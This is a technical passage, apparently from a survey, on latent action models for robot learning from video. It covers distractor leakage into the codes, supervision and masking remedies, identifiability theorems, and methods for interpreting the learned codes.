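Data augmentation can remove this ambiguity. During training, it adds one random offset to both of the encoder's frames and a different one to the decoder's input frame and target. In the example with $\alpha = 0.5$, shifting the encoder's frames by 6 cm raises the code by 3. The decoder has no information about that shift, so it can't subtract the extra 3, and its prediction is wrong. Only $\alpha = 0$ avoids the error. In the full linear model, augmentation leads to $z = M(q + \varepsilon)$, which has no scene term.

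With real images, random crops can serve as the offsets. This assumes the crop preserves the meaning of the change, which fails if it cuts out the gripper. Augmentation also leaves $\varepsilon$ in the code, so the code can still record the passer-by.

### Why the data need varied behavior

Demonstrations usually violate the assumption behind the PCA result, because an operator chooses each action by looking at the scene. Zhang and colleagues split the action into a part that the observation determines and a random part. The decoder can predict the first part from the current frame alone, so the code may contain only the random part. If an operator always moves the gripper about 4 cm toward the cup, the decoder can learn the 4 cm, and the code only has to record whether each movement was slightly longer or shorter.

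This also makes it easier for exogenous changes to dominate the code. If the current frame predicts 80% of the arm's variance of 1, only 0.2 is left for the code to explain. Even the weaker passer-by has a variance of 0.25, so a one-number code would record the passer-by instead of the arm.

In the simulations, codes contained less information about the action as the behavior became more predictable. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend more exploratory recordings and warn that expert demonstrations may not be enough.

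### Tests with moving backgrounds

In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested LAPO, a latent action method first developed for video games, on the Distracting Control Suite. In this benchmark, simulated bodies run, hop or walk in front of video backgrounds while the camera shakes and the bodies change color. The researchers used four bodies, 60 background videos, and 5,000 recordings of 1,000 steps for each body. They chose the hardest setting in which behavioral cloning still did well with every action labeled, so a low score would not simply mean that the task was too hard.

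The experiments used between 2 and 128 labeled recordings to translate the codes into real actions. With the distractors, LAPO, which also learned from unlabeled video, did worse than behavioral cloning trained only on the labeled recordings.

Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, later repeated the comparison with their own recordings of the same four bodies. LAPO's average return (total reward) was 24% of the expert's without distractors and 8% with them. The researchers also tested LAPO on a simulated robot arm in Meta-World, a set of manipulation tasks, with moving backgrounds but no camera shake. Its success rate fell from 85% to 64% of the expert's. This test is closer to ordinary robot manipulation, and its results suggest that a moving background is harmful but not always disastrous.

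When Nikulin and colleagues removed the codebook, a linear probe recovered the true actions much more accurately on clean video but hardly more accurately on video with distractors. They suggest that a tight limit on the code can make the encoder more likely to keep the distractors, because these may explain more of the change between frames than the actions do. Their explanation agrees with the linear model.

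Nikulin and colleagues then developed LAOM, a version of LAPO without the codebook and with four other changes:

- The encoder compares the current frame with one up to ten steps later, which by itself doubled the quality of the codes as measured by the probe.
- The code has 8,192 numbers instead of 128, which improved quality by another factor of 2.5.
- The decoder predicts compact features of the next frame instead of its pixels. By itself, this made training unstable and slightly worsened the codes.
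- Random shifts, rotations and changes of perspective stabilised training and gave a further improvement.

Together, the changes made the codes eight times better as measured by the probe, but at most doubled the performance of the resulting policies. LAOM was only slightly better than behavioral cloning on the labeled recordings.

A linear probe tests whether the code contains the action, but not how much else it contains. A code of 8,192 numbers can hold the action and most of the distractors. The policy must then learn to predict all these numbers from the current frame, including those that describe how the background video will continue. It may also learn chance correlations between the background and the action.

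### Using labels while learning the codes

Nikulin and colleagues also used LAOM's labeled recordings while learning the codes, by training a linear layer to predict the true action from each code. The combined loss is

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + w\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - Wz \rVert^2$$

where $a$ is the true action, $W$ is the linear layer, and $w$ is the weight of the new term. The average in that term covers only the labeled data.

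With 128 labeled recordings, about 2.5% of the data, average performance reached 44% of what behavioral cloning achieved with every label. Nikulin and colleagues report that supervision improved performance more than fourfold on average. It also made shorter codes practical, since reducing the code from 8,192 numbers to 64 lowered performance by 16% with supervision and 63% without it.

The passer-by example shows how the labels change the result. Suppose the arm's movement is the action, and the action error has weight $w$. A one-number code that tracks the passer-by has a prediction loss of 1 and an action error of 1, for a total of $1 + w$. A code that tracks the arm has a prediction loss of 4 and no action error, so training favors it once $w$ exceeds 3. The arm code is the better one even though its predicted frames are worse, so image quality alone is a poor way to choose between the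 two.

Zhang and colleagues prove that action labels remove the exogenous change completely, but only in the limit where the label term outweighs everything else. The proof also assumes that the agent and its surroundings affect separate directions of the observation, and that the labeled examples resemble the unlabeled ones. In their simulation, labeling 1% of the data was enough for the codes to capture the action despite strong exogenous movement.

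The need for similar examples seriously restricts robots that learn from human video, because the labels come from the robot. Nikulin and colleagues tested a related case by training the codes on recordings of three simulated bodies and using labels from a fourth. Supervision helped, but the final policy was no better than behavioral cloning on those labels alone. A human hand and a gripper may have more in common than a simulated cheetah and a humanoid, so the result does not rule out transfer from human video. The researchers suggest that hand tracking could supply substitute labels for first-person video.

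Even with supervision, LAOM's internal features retained the background. A separate decoder could reconstruct much of the original image from them, including the distractors. By contrast, the features of an inverse dynamics model trained only to predict actions omitted the background and the body's color.

### Information from the future frame

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, extend the linear model by separating the agent's state $s$ from the exogenous state $\xi$, which covers everything the agent does not control. An observation is $o = h(s, \xi)$, where $h$ represents both the camera and any image features computed from its pictures. The two changes are then

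$$q = h(s', \xi) - h(s, \xi), \qquad \varepsilon = h(s', \xi') - h(s', \xi)$$

where primes mark the next time step. The controllable change is what the observation would show if only the agent's state changed. The exogenous change is the effect of then replacing the old surroundings with the new ones.

The new surroundings $\xi'$ appear only in the second frame, so the decoder can get information about them only through the code. Lee and colleagues prove that every code that minimises the loss depends on $\xi'$, provided that the exogenous change affects every direction of the observation. They start with any code that contains no information about $\xi'$ and construct another with a lower loss, which copies as much of the second frame as the decoder can use.

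The theorem guarantees some leakage, but not necessarily much. Its condition fails in the passer-by example, where the arm and the passer-by affect separate numbers and a code can track the arm alone. The condition is more plausible in real video, where a change in lighting or a movement of the camera alters the pixels that show the arm.

Lee and colleagues measured leakage in LAPA's latent action model with a swap test on the Bridge robot recordings. In edited copies of the recordings, a different, simulated robot performs the same movement. The encoder received an original first frame and an edited second frame, and the decoder received the same first frame and the encoder's code. If the code described only the movement, the decoder should have drawn the original robot in its new position.

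The decoder's output looked like the edited second frame. Its PSNR against the original second frame was 7.3 dB lower than in normal reconstruction. Its PSNR against the edited frame was only 1.9 dB lower than when both of the encoder's frames and the decoder's input came from the edited recording. The code therefore carried the other robot's appearance, and the decoder used it.

However, the robot's appearance did differ between the encoder's two frames, so a code that summarizes every visual change should include that difference. Normal recordings contain no such sudden swap. The test shows that LAPA's codes can encode appearance, but it doesn't measure how much of a typical code is devoted to it.

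### Choosing what the model has to predict

How strongly exogenous changes affect the code depends on how often they happen and how much they alter the observation. Lee and colleagues write their average squared size as

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2 = P(\xi' \neq \xi)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h(s',\xi') - h(s',\xi)\rVert^2 \,\big|\, \xi' \neq \xi\big]$$

for a given agent state $s'$. The first factor is the probability that the surroundings change, and the second is the average effect when they do. Suppose the surroundings change in 20% of frame pairs. If each change has an average squared size of 20 in pixels, the product is 4. If image features reduce that size to 1.25, the product is 0.25. These are the two values from the passer-by example, so with the arm's variance still at 1, the choice of features would decide what a one-number code tracks.

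The videos determine the first factor, but engineers can choose the features. For this reason, Lee and colleagues call the visual representation the dominant factor in the size of the exogenous change. Changing the representation helps only if the new features respond less to the surroundings but still respond to the agent. If the new features also reduced the arm's variance from 1 to 0.1, the passer-by would still account for more of the variance than the arm.

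Lee and colleagues trained LAPA's latent action model from scratch on Bridge to compare remedies. The table gives the error of a linear probe for the arm's change of position, where 1 is no better than always guessing the average. The last column gives the swap test result. A positive value means the output was closer to the edited frame, which indicates leakage.

| Training | Probe error | Swap test |
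|---|---|---|
| Pixels, reconstruction loss only | 0.419 | +0.69 dB |
| DINOv2 features | 0.315 | −3.36 dB |
| Prediction across two versions of a scene | 0.359 | −3.18 dB |
| Action prediction | 0.120 | −3.95 dB |

DINOv2 features removed most of the leakage from the surroundings without any action labels, but action prediction did better on both measures. No version predicted the arm's rotation or the gripper's state better than guessing the average, so reducing leakage did not make the code record the grasp. The researchers attribute this failure to training from scratch on a small dataset.

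### What the other remedies have in common

"Prediction across two versions of a scene" uses pairs of recordings that show the same movement in different surroundings. The encoder computes a code from one recording, and the decoder uses it to predict the next frame of the other. Information about a passer-by who appears in only one recording doesn't help predict the other. In the linear model, this favors encoding changes that occur in both recordings.

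The method assumes that such pairs exist and that their exogenous changes are unrelated. Two cameras filming the same robot only partly satisfy this assumption. They shake independently and record different backgrounds, but if both film the same passer-by, the passer-by's movement appears in both recordings and can remain in the code.

Action prediction works in a similar way, because the label stays the same whatever happens in the background. For the codes $z$ and $\tilde{z}$ of the same movement in two different surroundings, Lee and colleagues prove that

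$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W(z - \tilde{z})\rVert^2 \le 6L_y + 3\eta$$

where $W$ is the linear layer that predicts the target from the code, $L_y$ is its prediction error, and $\eta$ is the most that the target itself can differ between the surroundings. For true action labels, $\eta$ is zero, so an error of 0.01 limits the difference to 0.06. Both methods therefore encourage the code to stay the same when only the surroundings change.

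The inequality covers only the part of the code that $W$ uses. If the action has seven numbers and the code has 32, at least 25 independent directions in the code have no effect on the predicted action and can still encode the background. The target can constrain the whole code only if it has at least as many numbers as the code.

Optical flow contains many more numbers and needs no action labels, so Lee and colleagues also use it as a target. But a passer-by creates optical flow too. Without a mask or a correction for camera movement, flow is less affected by changes in color than by movement in the background.

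On one task in the Distracting Control Suite, where colors and camera positions change, the remedies raised normalized return from 0.05 to between 0.15 and 0.18. Flow prediction scored highest, but the differences among the remedies were small compared with the variation between trials.

Another way to use less of the background is to leave it out of the loss. Fechner and colleagues use a segmentation model to find the agent in each frame and train on

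$$L = \frac{1}{\lVert m \rVert_1}\,\lVert m \odot (\hat{o}' - o') \rVert^2$$

where $m$ is 1 for pixels that show the agent and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies the two images pixel by pixel, and $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the number of agent pixels. The passer-by's pixels then contribute nothing to the loss. With distractors, this method, MaskLAM, reached 36% of the expert's return on the four simulated bodies, compared with LAPO's 8% and 57% for LAOM trained with action labels. On the robot arm, it reached 83% of the expert's success rate, slightly above the 78% for LAOM with labels.

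Masking assumes that the agent's pixels change mainly because the agent acts. A shaking camera breaks this assumption because it also moves the agent across the image. The mask may also exclude a cup that the robot is pushing, and then the cup's movement does not count toward the loss, even though the robot caused it. The encoder still receives the whole image and can learn about the cup if that helps predict the arm.

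Zhang and colleagues also suggest cleaning the data, for example by removing clips in which the camera shakes. This works only if a person or program can recognise the harmful clips and enough varied behavior remains afterward. It suits collections filmed mostly with fixed cameras, but head-mounted cameras move nearly all the time, so removing every clip with camera movement would leave little to learn from.

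### How much labeling "unsupervised" methods still use

When researchers call a latent action method unsupervised, they usually mean that it learns its codes without action labels, though it may still need labels to translate those codes into actions. At the largest label budget in Nikulin and colleagues' comparison, both versions of LAOM used the same 128 labeled recordings, or 128,000 labeled steps. The supervised version used them to learn the codes and to translate them, while the unsupervised version used them only for translation. The large gain from supervision therefore required no additional labels.

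Nikulin and colleagues also used the true actions for the full dataset to tune the latent action methods, choosing the settings that gave the lowest linear-probe error. They say they did this to estimate the best performance each method could reach, and that practical projects usually can't tune this way. A team with only 2.5% of the labels might choose worse settings, so even the results for unsupervised LAOM may be optimistic.

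MaskLAM learns its codes using the agent's location in the video instead of action labels. A box marks the agent in each video's first frame, and a pretrained segmentation model tracks it through the rest. The method still needs action labels afterward to translate the codes into actions. On the robot arm, about 2,000 labels were enough to approach its best performance, while LAPO needed nearly a hundred times as many to catch up.

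Prediction across two versions of a scene also requires outside information that both recordings show the same movement. In the Bridge experiment, the edited copies provided that information. Nikulin and colleagues also point out that researchers currently cannot assess the quality of latent actions without action labels.

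## When a latent code can have one fixed meaning

A latent action model could exclude all information about passers-by from its codes and still produce codes that nobody can label, because the same code may stand for different movements in different scenes without increasing the reconstruction loss. Theorists treat this as a question of identifiability. The true actions are identifiable if every set of codes that minimises the loss matches them up to renaming. The definition allows renaming because unlabeled video doesn't determine whether "left" is number 1 or number 2.

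### One code with two meanings

Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, gives an example with two actions and two codes. The encoder assigns the codes differently in two states:

| State | Code for "left" | Code for "right" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |

The decoder receives the current frame as well as the code, so it can learn both rules. Given code 1, it draws the arm further left in state A and further right in state B. Every predicted frame is correct and the loss is zero, so further training does not remove the swap.

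The swap makes grounding require more labeled examples. If every code has a fixed meaning, one table can translate codes into commands, and eight labeled examples could fill it for eight movements. If each of 20 scenes had its own assignment of codes to movements, the translation would also depend on the image, and filling all 20 tables could take 160 examples.

### Three requirements

Let $x$ be the current observation, $a$ the action and $x' = g(x,a)$ the next observation. The encoder gives each code $z$ a probability $q(z \mid x, x')$. Lachapelle sets three requirements for every combination of state and action in the data:

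- **Determinism.** The encoder always gives the same code to the same action in the same state. In symbols, $q(z \mid x, g(x,a))$ is 1 for a single code $z = v(x,a)$ and 0 for all others.
- **Disentanglement.** The code depends on the action but not on the state, so $v(x,a) = v(a)$. The swapped codes violate this requirement.
- **Informativeness.** Different actions get different codes, so $v(a_1) \neq v(a_2)$ whenever $a_1 \neq a_2$.

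Reconstruction alone does not enforce these conditions. For example, a code large enough to copy the whole next frame allows perfect reconstruction, but it changes with the state, which violates disentanglement.

At the other extreme, the operator always makes the same move in a given state. The decoder then doesn't need the code, so the encoder can violate informativeness by outputting code 1 for every movement, and the loss is still zero.

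### What the theorem guarantees

Lachapelle analyses a latent action model with a finite list of codes and the loss

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_z q(z \mid x,x')\,\lVert x' - D(x,z)\rVert^2 + \beta H(q)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the decoder, $H$ is the entropy of the encoder's output and $\beta$ is a positive weight. The entropy is zero when the encoder gives all the probability to one code, and about 0.69 when it splits the probability equally between two. The encoder and decoder must both be continuous, which means that a small change in the input cannot cause a sudden jump in the output.

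The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The dynamics $g(x,a)$ are continuous in the state $x$.
- Different actions have different visible effects in every state, so $g(x,a_1) \neq g(x,a_2)$.
- The states in which each action occurs form one connected region.
- For any two actions, there is at least one state in which both occur.

If there are also at least as many codes as actions, every solution that minimises the loss meets all three requirements. Continuous dynamics and distinct effects are enough for determinism. Adding connected regions also gives disentanglement, and adding shared states gives informativeness.

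Connected regions matter in the proof of disentanglement because the probability of each code changes continuously with the state. Suppose the code for "left" is 1 in one state and 2 in another, and "left" occurs in every state along some path between them. The probability of code 1 must fall from 1 to 0 along that path, so it passes through 0.5, where the entropy is above zero. This assignment of codes cannot minimise the loss, because the assumptions guarantee that zero loss is achievable.

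Shared states also prevent different actions from having the same code. If "left" and "right" had the same code, the decoder would receive identical inputs for two different outcomes in any state where both actions occur, so it would have to get at least one of them wrong.

### Testing the assumptions on a robot arm

Manipulation often violates the continuity assumption. When a finger slides a cup along a table, starting 1 mm further over changes the cup's final position by at most about 1 mm. But near the rim, pushing 1 mm higher may knock the cup over. The outcome changes abruptly at that height, and the code for the same push could change there too.

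Contact also violates the assumption about visible effects. The commands "down 1 cm" and "down 3 cm" produce visibly different motions when a gripper is in free space. When the gripper already rests on a block bolted to the table, both commands leave the picture unchanged, so the encoder receives the same pair of frames for two different actions. The assumption covers every state, so one such state violates it.

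The requirement for connected regions is hard to meet because grippers mostly close near objects. If the recordings show the gripper closing around a cup and around a sponge but nowhere in between, closing could have code 5 at the cup and code 6 at the sponge. Recordings of the gripper closing in empty space might join the two regions. Such recordings could not join two different kitchens, because no continuous series of camera images leads from one to the other. The theorem therefore allows codes to have different meanings in different kitchens. In the reconstruction-only baseline in *SALA*, codes group by scene instead of by action, which is consistent with this problem but may have other causes.

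One response is to use only variables that describe the robot, such as the motion of the gripper. *World Action Verifier* (2026) analyses an inverse dynamics model of this kind, trained on labeled data. If those variables change independently of the rest of the scene, a movement covered by the training data is still covered when the robot makes it in a new kitchen. Contact again breaks this independence, because a block under the gripper affects how the gripper moves.

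Opening and closing the gripper can violate the shared-state assumption. Operators usually close a gripper when it is open and open it when it is closed, so the two actions may never occur in the same state. The encoder can then use one code, say code 3, for both. The decoder sees whether the gripper is open or closed and predicts the opposite state, so every prediction is correct even though code 3 means "switch" rather than "open" or "close".

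A policy that receives the camera image could still use code 3 successfully, so *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) relies on a weaker condition, called supported outcome identifiability. A state and a code together must determine the next observation, but the code can mean different things in different states. Accurate reconstruction helps satisfy this condition. If the decoder's predictions are within 1 mm of the truth, two outcomes with the same starting state and code can differ by at most 2 mm. Code 3 and Lachapelle's swapped codes both satisfy the condition, so a code can be good enough for control without giving a person a reliable label.

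### How far the theorem applies to real systems

Lachapelle's analysis excludes exogenous change by assuming that the next observation depends only on the current one and the action. It also assumes a finite list of actions, unlimited data and an exact minimum of the loss, whereas robot commands are usually continuous and training stops at an approximate solution.

Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* that when video contains exogenous changes, such as a moving background, learning the underlying state from it can take exponentially more data than learning from recordings with action labels. This is a worst-case result, so it does not predict how much data a particular robot would need.

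The encoders in LAPA and similar systems are not continuous, because rounding to a codebook entry can switch the code abruptly. Lachapelle conjectures that such encoders could change a code's meaning even within a connected region. The theorem therefore only partly supports Lachapelle's suggestion that it explains why discrete codes work well in practice.

### When different actions look the same

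Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity*, argue that video cannot determine the true action in general, however good the encoder is. They describe how an action becomes a visible change in two steps:

$$\Delta s = F(s, a, \xi), \qquad \Delta x = R(s, \Delta s, \xi)$$

$F$ turns the state $s$, the action $a$ and everything the agent does not control, $\xi$, into a physical change $\Delta s$. $R$ turns $\Delta s$ into a change in the image, $\Delta x$. A latent action model has to work backward from $\Delta x$, but both steps can be many-to-one, just as squaring gives 1 for both 1 and −1.

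Information can be lost when a command causes a physical change and when a camera records that change. For example, a gripper can push a drawer shut, or move along with it while a spring pulls it shut. The physical change can be identical even though the commands differ. Different elbow movements can then produce the same image if the robot's body hides the elbow from the camera.

This does not contradict Lachapelle's theorem, whose assumptions exclude such cases. More video of the same kind cannot resolve these cases, but another camera might reveal the elbow, and a force sensor might distinguish pushing from following. The argument shows that ambiguity is possible, but not how often it occurs in robot recordings.

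Nam and colleagues point out that a weaker form of identification may still be possible. Existing theorems show that the separate factors behind a change can be recovered if they are independent given the current state, vary enough between states and combine without losing information. If the factors were the movements of an arm and a passer-by, each would get its own number, but the order and scales of the numbers would be unknown, so the theorems would not be enough to tell which number describes the arm. Nam and colleagues do not claim that their method meets these conditions.

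### Learning from several demonstrators

In *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, Schur (2026) uses information about who was acting. For example, when a television changes channel in a video, a viewer may have pressed a remote control, or the set may be faulty. If the channel changes equally often for every viewer, the television is the likelier cause. If the rate differs between viewers, their choices must be responsible, provided that the viewer's identity affects the television only through those choices.

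Data from one demonstrator cannot settle what each action does. Suppose a cup ends up on the left half the time and on the right half the time. The demonstrator might be using two actions equally often, one that always puts the cup on the left and one that always puts it on the right. Or the two actions might be used equally often but each produce its usual result only 75% of the time. Both explanations predict the same even split in the videos.

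With several demonstrators, the probability of the next observation for demonstrator $e$ is

$$p(x' \mid x, e) = \sum_a p(x' \mid x, a)\,\pi_e(a \mid x)$$

where $\pi_e(a \mid x)$ is how often that person chooses action $a$ in state $x$. The effects of the actions, $p(x' \mid x,a)$, are the same for everyone. Many combinations of effects and choices can still fit the data, so Schur selects the one in which the actions' effects span the smallest volume. In other words, the method attributes no more influence to the actions than the differences between demonstrators require.

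This gives the right answer only if the demonstrators behave very differently. Suppose "push left" moves a cup left 90% of the time and "push right" moves it left 10% of the time. If Ana always pushes left and Ben always pushes right, the cup moves left in 90% of Ana's videos and 10% of Ben's, which match the true effects of the two actions. If Ana pushes left 75% of the time and Ben does so 25% of the time, the rates are 70% and 30%. The smallest-volume explanation is then the incorrect one, that Ana and Ben each use a single action, with effects of 70% and 30%.

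Schur's exact condition, called "sufficiently scattered", excludes this case. With two actions, it requires one demonstrator who always chooses the first and another who always chooses the second. With more actions, each action must have some demonstrators who never use it in the given state. There must also be at least as many demonstrators as actions, and the actions must have distinguishable effects. At the bolted block, the method could identify only the combined effect of the two downward commands.

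These conditions apply to each state separately, so the numbering could still differ between states. Continuity and a connected set of observations make the numbering the same in every state, as in Lachapelle's theorem. If the observations fall into separate regions, each region may have its own numbering.

This model improves on Lachapelle's by allowing the next observation to be partly random. A passer-by who appears equally often behind every demonstrator then counts as background randomness rather than as part of the action. But if one worker's bench stands beside a busy corridor, the worker's identity affects the video directly and the argument fails. Head-mounted cameras cause a similar problem when people turn their heads differently while making the same hand movement. Large video collections also rarely show several people in exactly the same state, because each person tends to work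 in a different place.

Schur proposes a training loss based on the theorem, with one term that favors small volume and another that keeps the learned demonstrators from becoming too similar. The paper does not test this loss, so its performance on imperfect data is unknown.

### Why a consistent code still has no name

Under these conditions, the theory justifies treating a code as consistent: whatever it stands for in one state, it stands for in the others. It never supplies the name. Let $\rho$ be any renumbering of the codes. If the encoder outputs $\rho(z)$ instead of $z$, the decoder can undo the change:

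$$D_{\text{new}}(x, \rho(z)) = D(x, z)$$

Renumbering the codes throughout the model leaves every predicted frame the same, so no amount of unlabeled video can favor one numbering over another. Adding structure to the codes doesn't solve this. *OneLA* (2026) builds its latent actions from a shared set of motion directions, learned from 1.79 million clips, but its training does not assign meanings to those directions.

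Labels can determine which code stands for which action. In Schur's theorem, knowing the correct labels for the codes in one state is enough to fix their meaning in every state, provided that the observations form one connected region. If the observations form separate regions, each region needs its own labels.

A person could also label each code by describing what the decoder draws for it. This label gives the visible effect instead of the command.

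Nam and colleagues' experiments suggest that labels help more with some codes than with others. Their method learns a codebook of small local changes, such as an edge shifting sideways, and combines them into one continuous latent action. They compared it with LAPO on two simulated bodies with distracting backgrounds. LAPO's codes were slightly easier to predict from the current frame, but much harder to translate into the true actions. As the number of labeled recordings rose from 16 to 128, the average return on the cheetah task rose from 34.1 to 60.7 for one version of their method and from 4.8 to 14.7 for LAPO. On the walker task, their method's return rose from 27.7 to 33.9, while LAPO's fell slightly.

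Returns varied widely between episodes. The local changes may not explain the whole gain, because that version also predicts DINOv2 features, whereas LAPO predicts pixels. With 32 labeled recordings, the best pixel-based version of Nam and colleagues' method scored 20.5 on the cheetah task, compared with 43.8 for the best feature-based version.

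## What has been read from latent codes in practice

Nobody can label a latent code from unlabeled video alone, so researchers study its effects. They generate images showing how the code changes a picture, predict recorded actions from it, or apply it to another scene or body. Some policies discard their codes before controlling a robot, so a label for one of those codes describes only how the policy was trained.

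### Drawing the effect of a code

A latent action model's decoder turns a frame and a code into the next frame, so it can also be used to read the codes. Ye, Jang and colleagues gave LAPA's decoder a camera image with each code and inspected the resulting pictures.

"Latent Action Pretraining from Videos" labels every code in a small version of LAPA, trained on Language Table with one token that has eight possible values. The labels are left and forward (0), left and back (1), right and back (2), slightly right (3), right (4), back (5), no movement (6) and forward (7). The paper also plots the codes against the true two-dimensional commands, and movements with the same code form clusters. These clusters are stronger evidence than images decoded from the codes, because the commands come from outside the model.

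This small dictionary has no code for "right and forward", so that movement has to share a code with another movement. If the encoder assigned it the code for "right" or "forward", the label would be wrong by about 45 degrees. Larger dictionaries captured finer distinctions, but every code needs its own label.

LAPA's main version has 4,096 possible codes. After training on a mixture of robots, the code [1,1,3,2] moved the gripper down and to the left in pictures of different robots and settings, while [3,2,0,1] moved it up a little. Ye, Jang and colleagues call this analysis qualitative and chose the examples themselves, so it does not show that every code has a meaning. By contrast, if 59 randomly drawn codes all had a consistent effect, one could be 95% confident that at least 95% of the codes do.

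Some codes learned from human video stand for camera movement. The codes [3,5,2,7] and [5,6,7,6] both correspond to a slight downward movement, although they differ in all four tokens. The codes for moving right, [4,0,0,4], and slightly up, [4,2,0,0], have the same first and third tokens. In these examples, at least, a person could not interpret each token separately.

The decoder can also draw the result of a series of codes. Ye, Jang and colleagues gave the pretrained policy an image and the instruction "take the broccoli out of the pot", then used the decoder to draw the result of the codes the policy predicted. The drawn arm reached for the broccoli and moved down to grab it, and the broccoli disappeared as the arm moved away. The gripper may have carried it off, or the decoder may have failed to draw it.

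The decoder's picture depends on the frame as well as the code. If nearly every training clip with an arm above a pot shows the arm going down, the decoder might draw that movement whatever code it receives. *DreamX* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in a latent action model built from a pretrained video generator, changing the codes while keeping the first frame and the random noise fixed. The original codes produced a grasp and a lift, altered codes disrupted the handling of the object, and setting the codes to zero removed most of the movement. The codes therefore affected the drawn motion, though zeros may also have been unusual inputs.

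### Predicting known actions from a code

Probes give each set of codes a numerical score. A good score shows that the probe can extract information about the recorded actions from the codes.

On the LARY benchmark, Kim and colleagues report an average error of 0.17 for DreamX and 0.97 for LAPA. The error is normalized, so a value near 1 should be no better than always guessing the average action. But DreamX's code is much larger. LAPA encodes a pair of frames in 12 bits, whereas DreamX encodes a whole clip, using four long lists of numbers for each compressed frame. Compressing each list to 32 numbers raised DreamX's error only to 0.22, so the extra length accounts for little of its advantage.

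Probe accuracy also depends on where in the network the probe reads. *WLA³* (Liu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the large internal feature that several models compute with the smaller latent action they pass to other components. The table gives the accuracy of probes that classify the action in a clip, averaged over human and robot video.

| Model | Internal feature | Final latent action |
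|---|---|---|
| WLA³ | 70.75% | 67.89% |
| DiLA | 63.26% | 63.97% |
| DreamDojo | 61.55% | 52.39% |
| CLAP | 59.17% | 46.75% |
| MVP-LAM | 50.96% | 18.34% |

MVP-LAM loses most of this information in the last step of compression. A probe on its internal feature would be misleading about what a policy could learn from its latent actions.

A probe can also score well because the codes describe the scene rather than the movement. Suppose operators always close the gripper when it is beside a cup. A probe can then predict "close" from a code that records only "gripper beside a cup". Fitting a second probe to the current frame alone would reveal this. If that probe has an error of 0.40 and the probe on the codes has an error of 0.38, the codes add very little information beyond the frame.

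A poor score does not prove that the information is missing, either. A probe that receives only the "switch" code described earlier cannot distinguish opening from closing, but it could if it also received the current image.

For someone checking a robot, the most important limit of probe scores is that they don't show whether the policy uses what the probe found. Suppose the fifth number of a code records how far the gripper opens, but the network that produces the commands gives this number a weight of zero. The probe predicts the opening perfectly, even though changing the number has no effect on the robot. Nikulin and colleagues also found with LAOM that probe scores translate poorly into performance.

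### Applying a code to another scene

If a code describes a movement, it should produce the same movement in a different video. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, tested this with a model trained on a large collection of YouTube videos. They took codes from a video of a man moving left and applied them to a video of a flying ball. In the generated video, the ball stopped and moved left. They then inferred codes from that video and applied them to the original scene, where the man moved left again.

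In the notation used earlier, with $A$ and $B$ for the two videos and primes for later frames, the test is

$$z = E(x_A, x'_A), \quad \hat{x}'_B = D(x_B, z), \quad \tilde{z} = E(x_B, \hat{x}'_B), \quad \hat{x}'_A = D(x_A, \tilde{z})$$

If the round trip preserves the code, the last prediction should be nearly as good as one made with $z$ directly. On videos of human activity, the perceptual error rose from 0.19 to 0.24 for one type of continuous code, but only from 0.32 to 0.33 for the most restricted discrete codes.

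The smaller increase does not mean that the discrete codes are more meaningful, because a code that never changed would show no increase and describe nothing. The discrete codes improved predictions only slightly over a model with no code. When a person walked into a scene, the discrete codes produced a vague blob, while continuous codes reproduced the person's entrance.

Codes could also pass this test by copying the whole next frame. To check for this, Garrido and colleagues joined unrelated videos so that the scene changed abruptly. The prediction error at least doubled for every type of code, so none could copy a frame completely. The codes still carried some of the new scene, and less restricted codes carried more.

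In another example, the researchers applied the walking man's codes to a video of two people, and only the person nearest to the man's position in the picture began to move. Such a code could be labeled "whatever is at this place in the image moves left". If the camera filmed a robot from the front instead of from behind, the same code would mean that the robot moves toward its other side.

Because of this camera dependence, a small network that Garrido and colleagues trained to convert robot commands into codes at first learned to output a code that produced no movement. It received only the command, which wasn't enough to determine the code. For example, if a command moves the arm left in half of the camera views (code −1) and right in the other half (code +1), the guess with the lowest squared error is 0, or no movement. The conversion worked once the network also received features of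 earlier frames. Using this network, the model could plan simple arm movements about as well as a similar model trained on labeled actions. Codes can therefore be useful for control even without a fixed mapping between codes and commands.

*Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* (Huang, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2026) compared codes learned with and without motion labels. With labels, a code that moved a robot's right gripper to the right and upward in the image moved a person's right hand the same way. Videos generated from codes learned without labels contained duplicated hands and floating objects. Huang and colleagues suggest that these codes may have recorded perceptual features such as optical flow.

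Optical flow would explain the errors, because the same flow could move part of the table if the hand is in a different place in the new scene. But the researchers inferred this from the faulty images and did not measure it. They also report that labels helped a robot choose better actions, with success on unfamiliar kinds of object rising from 13% to 18%. That comparison removed both the labels and a form of data augmentation, so it does not isolate the effect of the labels.

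Huang and colleagues also made a two-dimensional map of 7,000 codes. Without motion labels, codes from a humanoid robot and from human video overlapped, while those from a single-armed robot formed a separate group. The humanoid and human videos both came from head-mounted cameras, so the codes may have grouped by viewpoint. With labels, all three groups overlapped. This overlap does not show that nearby codes stand for the same movement, because "lift" for one body could still lie beside "lower" for another.

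### Comparing human and robot codes

Liu and colleagues directly tested whether a probe trained on latent codes from one kind of body also works on codes from another. They chose twelve kinds of action that appear in both human and robot videos, fitted a linear probe to the codes from one set of videos, and tested it on the codes from the other set. If the twelve actions were equally common, guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

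| Model | Same kind of body | Human to robot or robot to human |
|---|---|---|
| WLA³ | 48.38% | 20.98% |
| DiLA | 39.88% | 15.71% |
| LAPA | 19.77% | 14.31% |
| CLAP | 34.63% | 10.69% |

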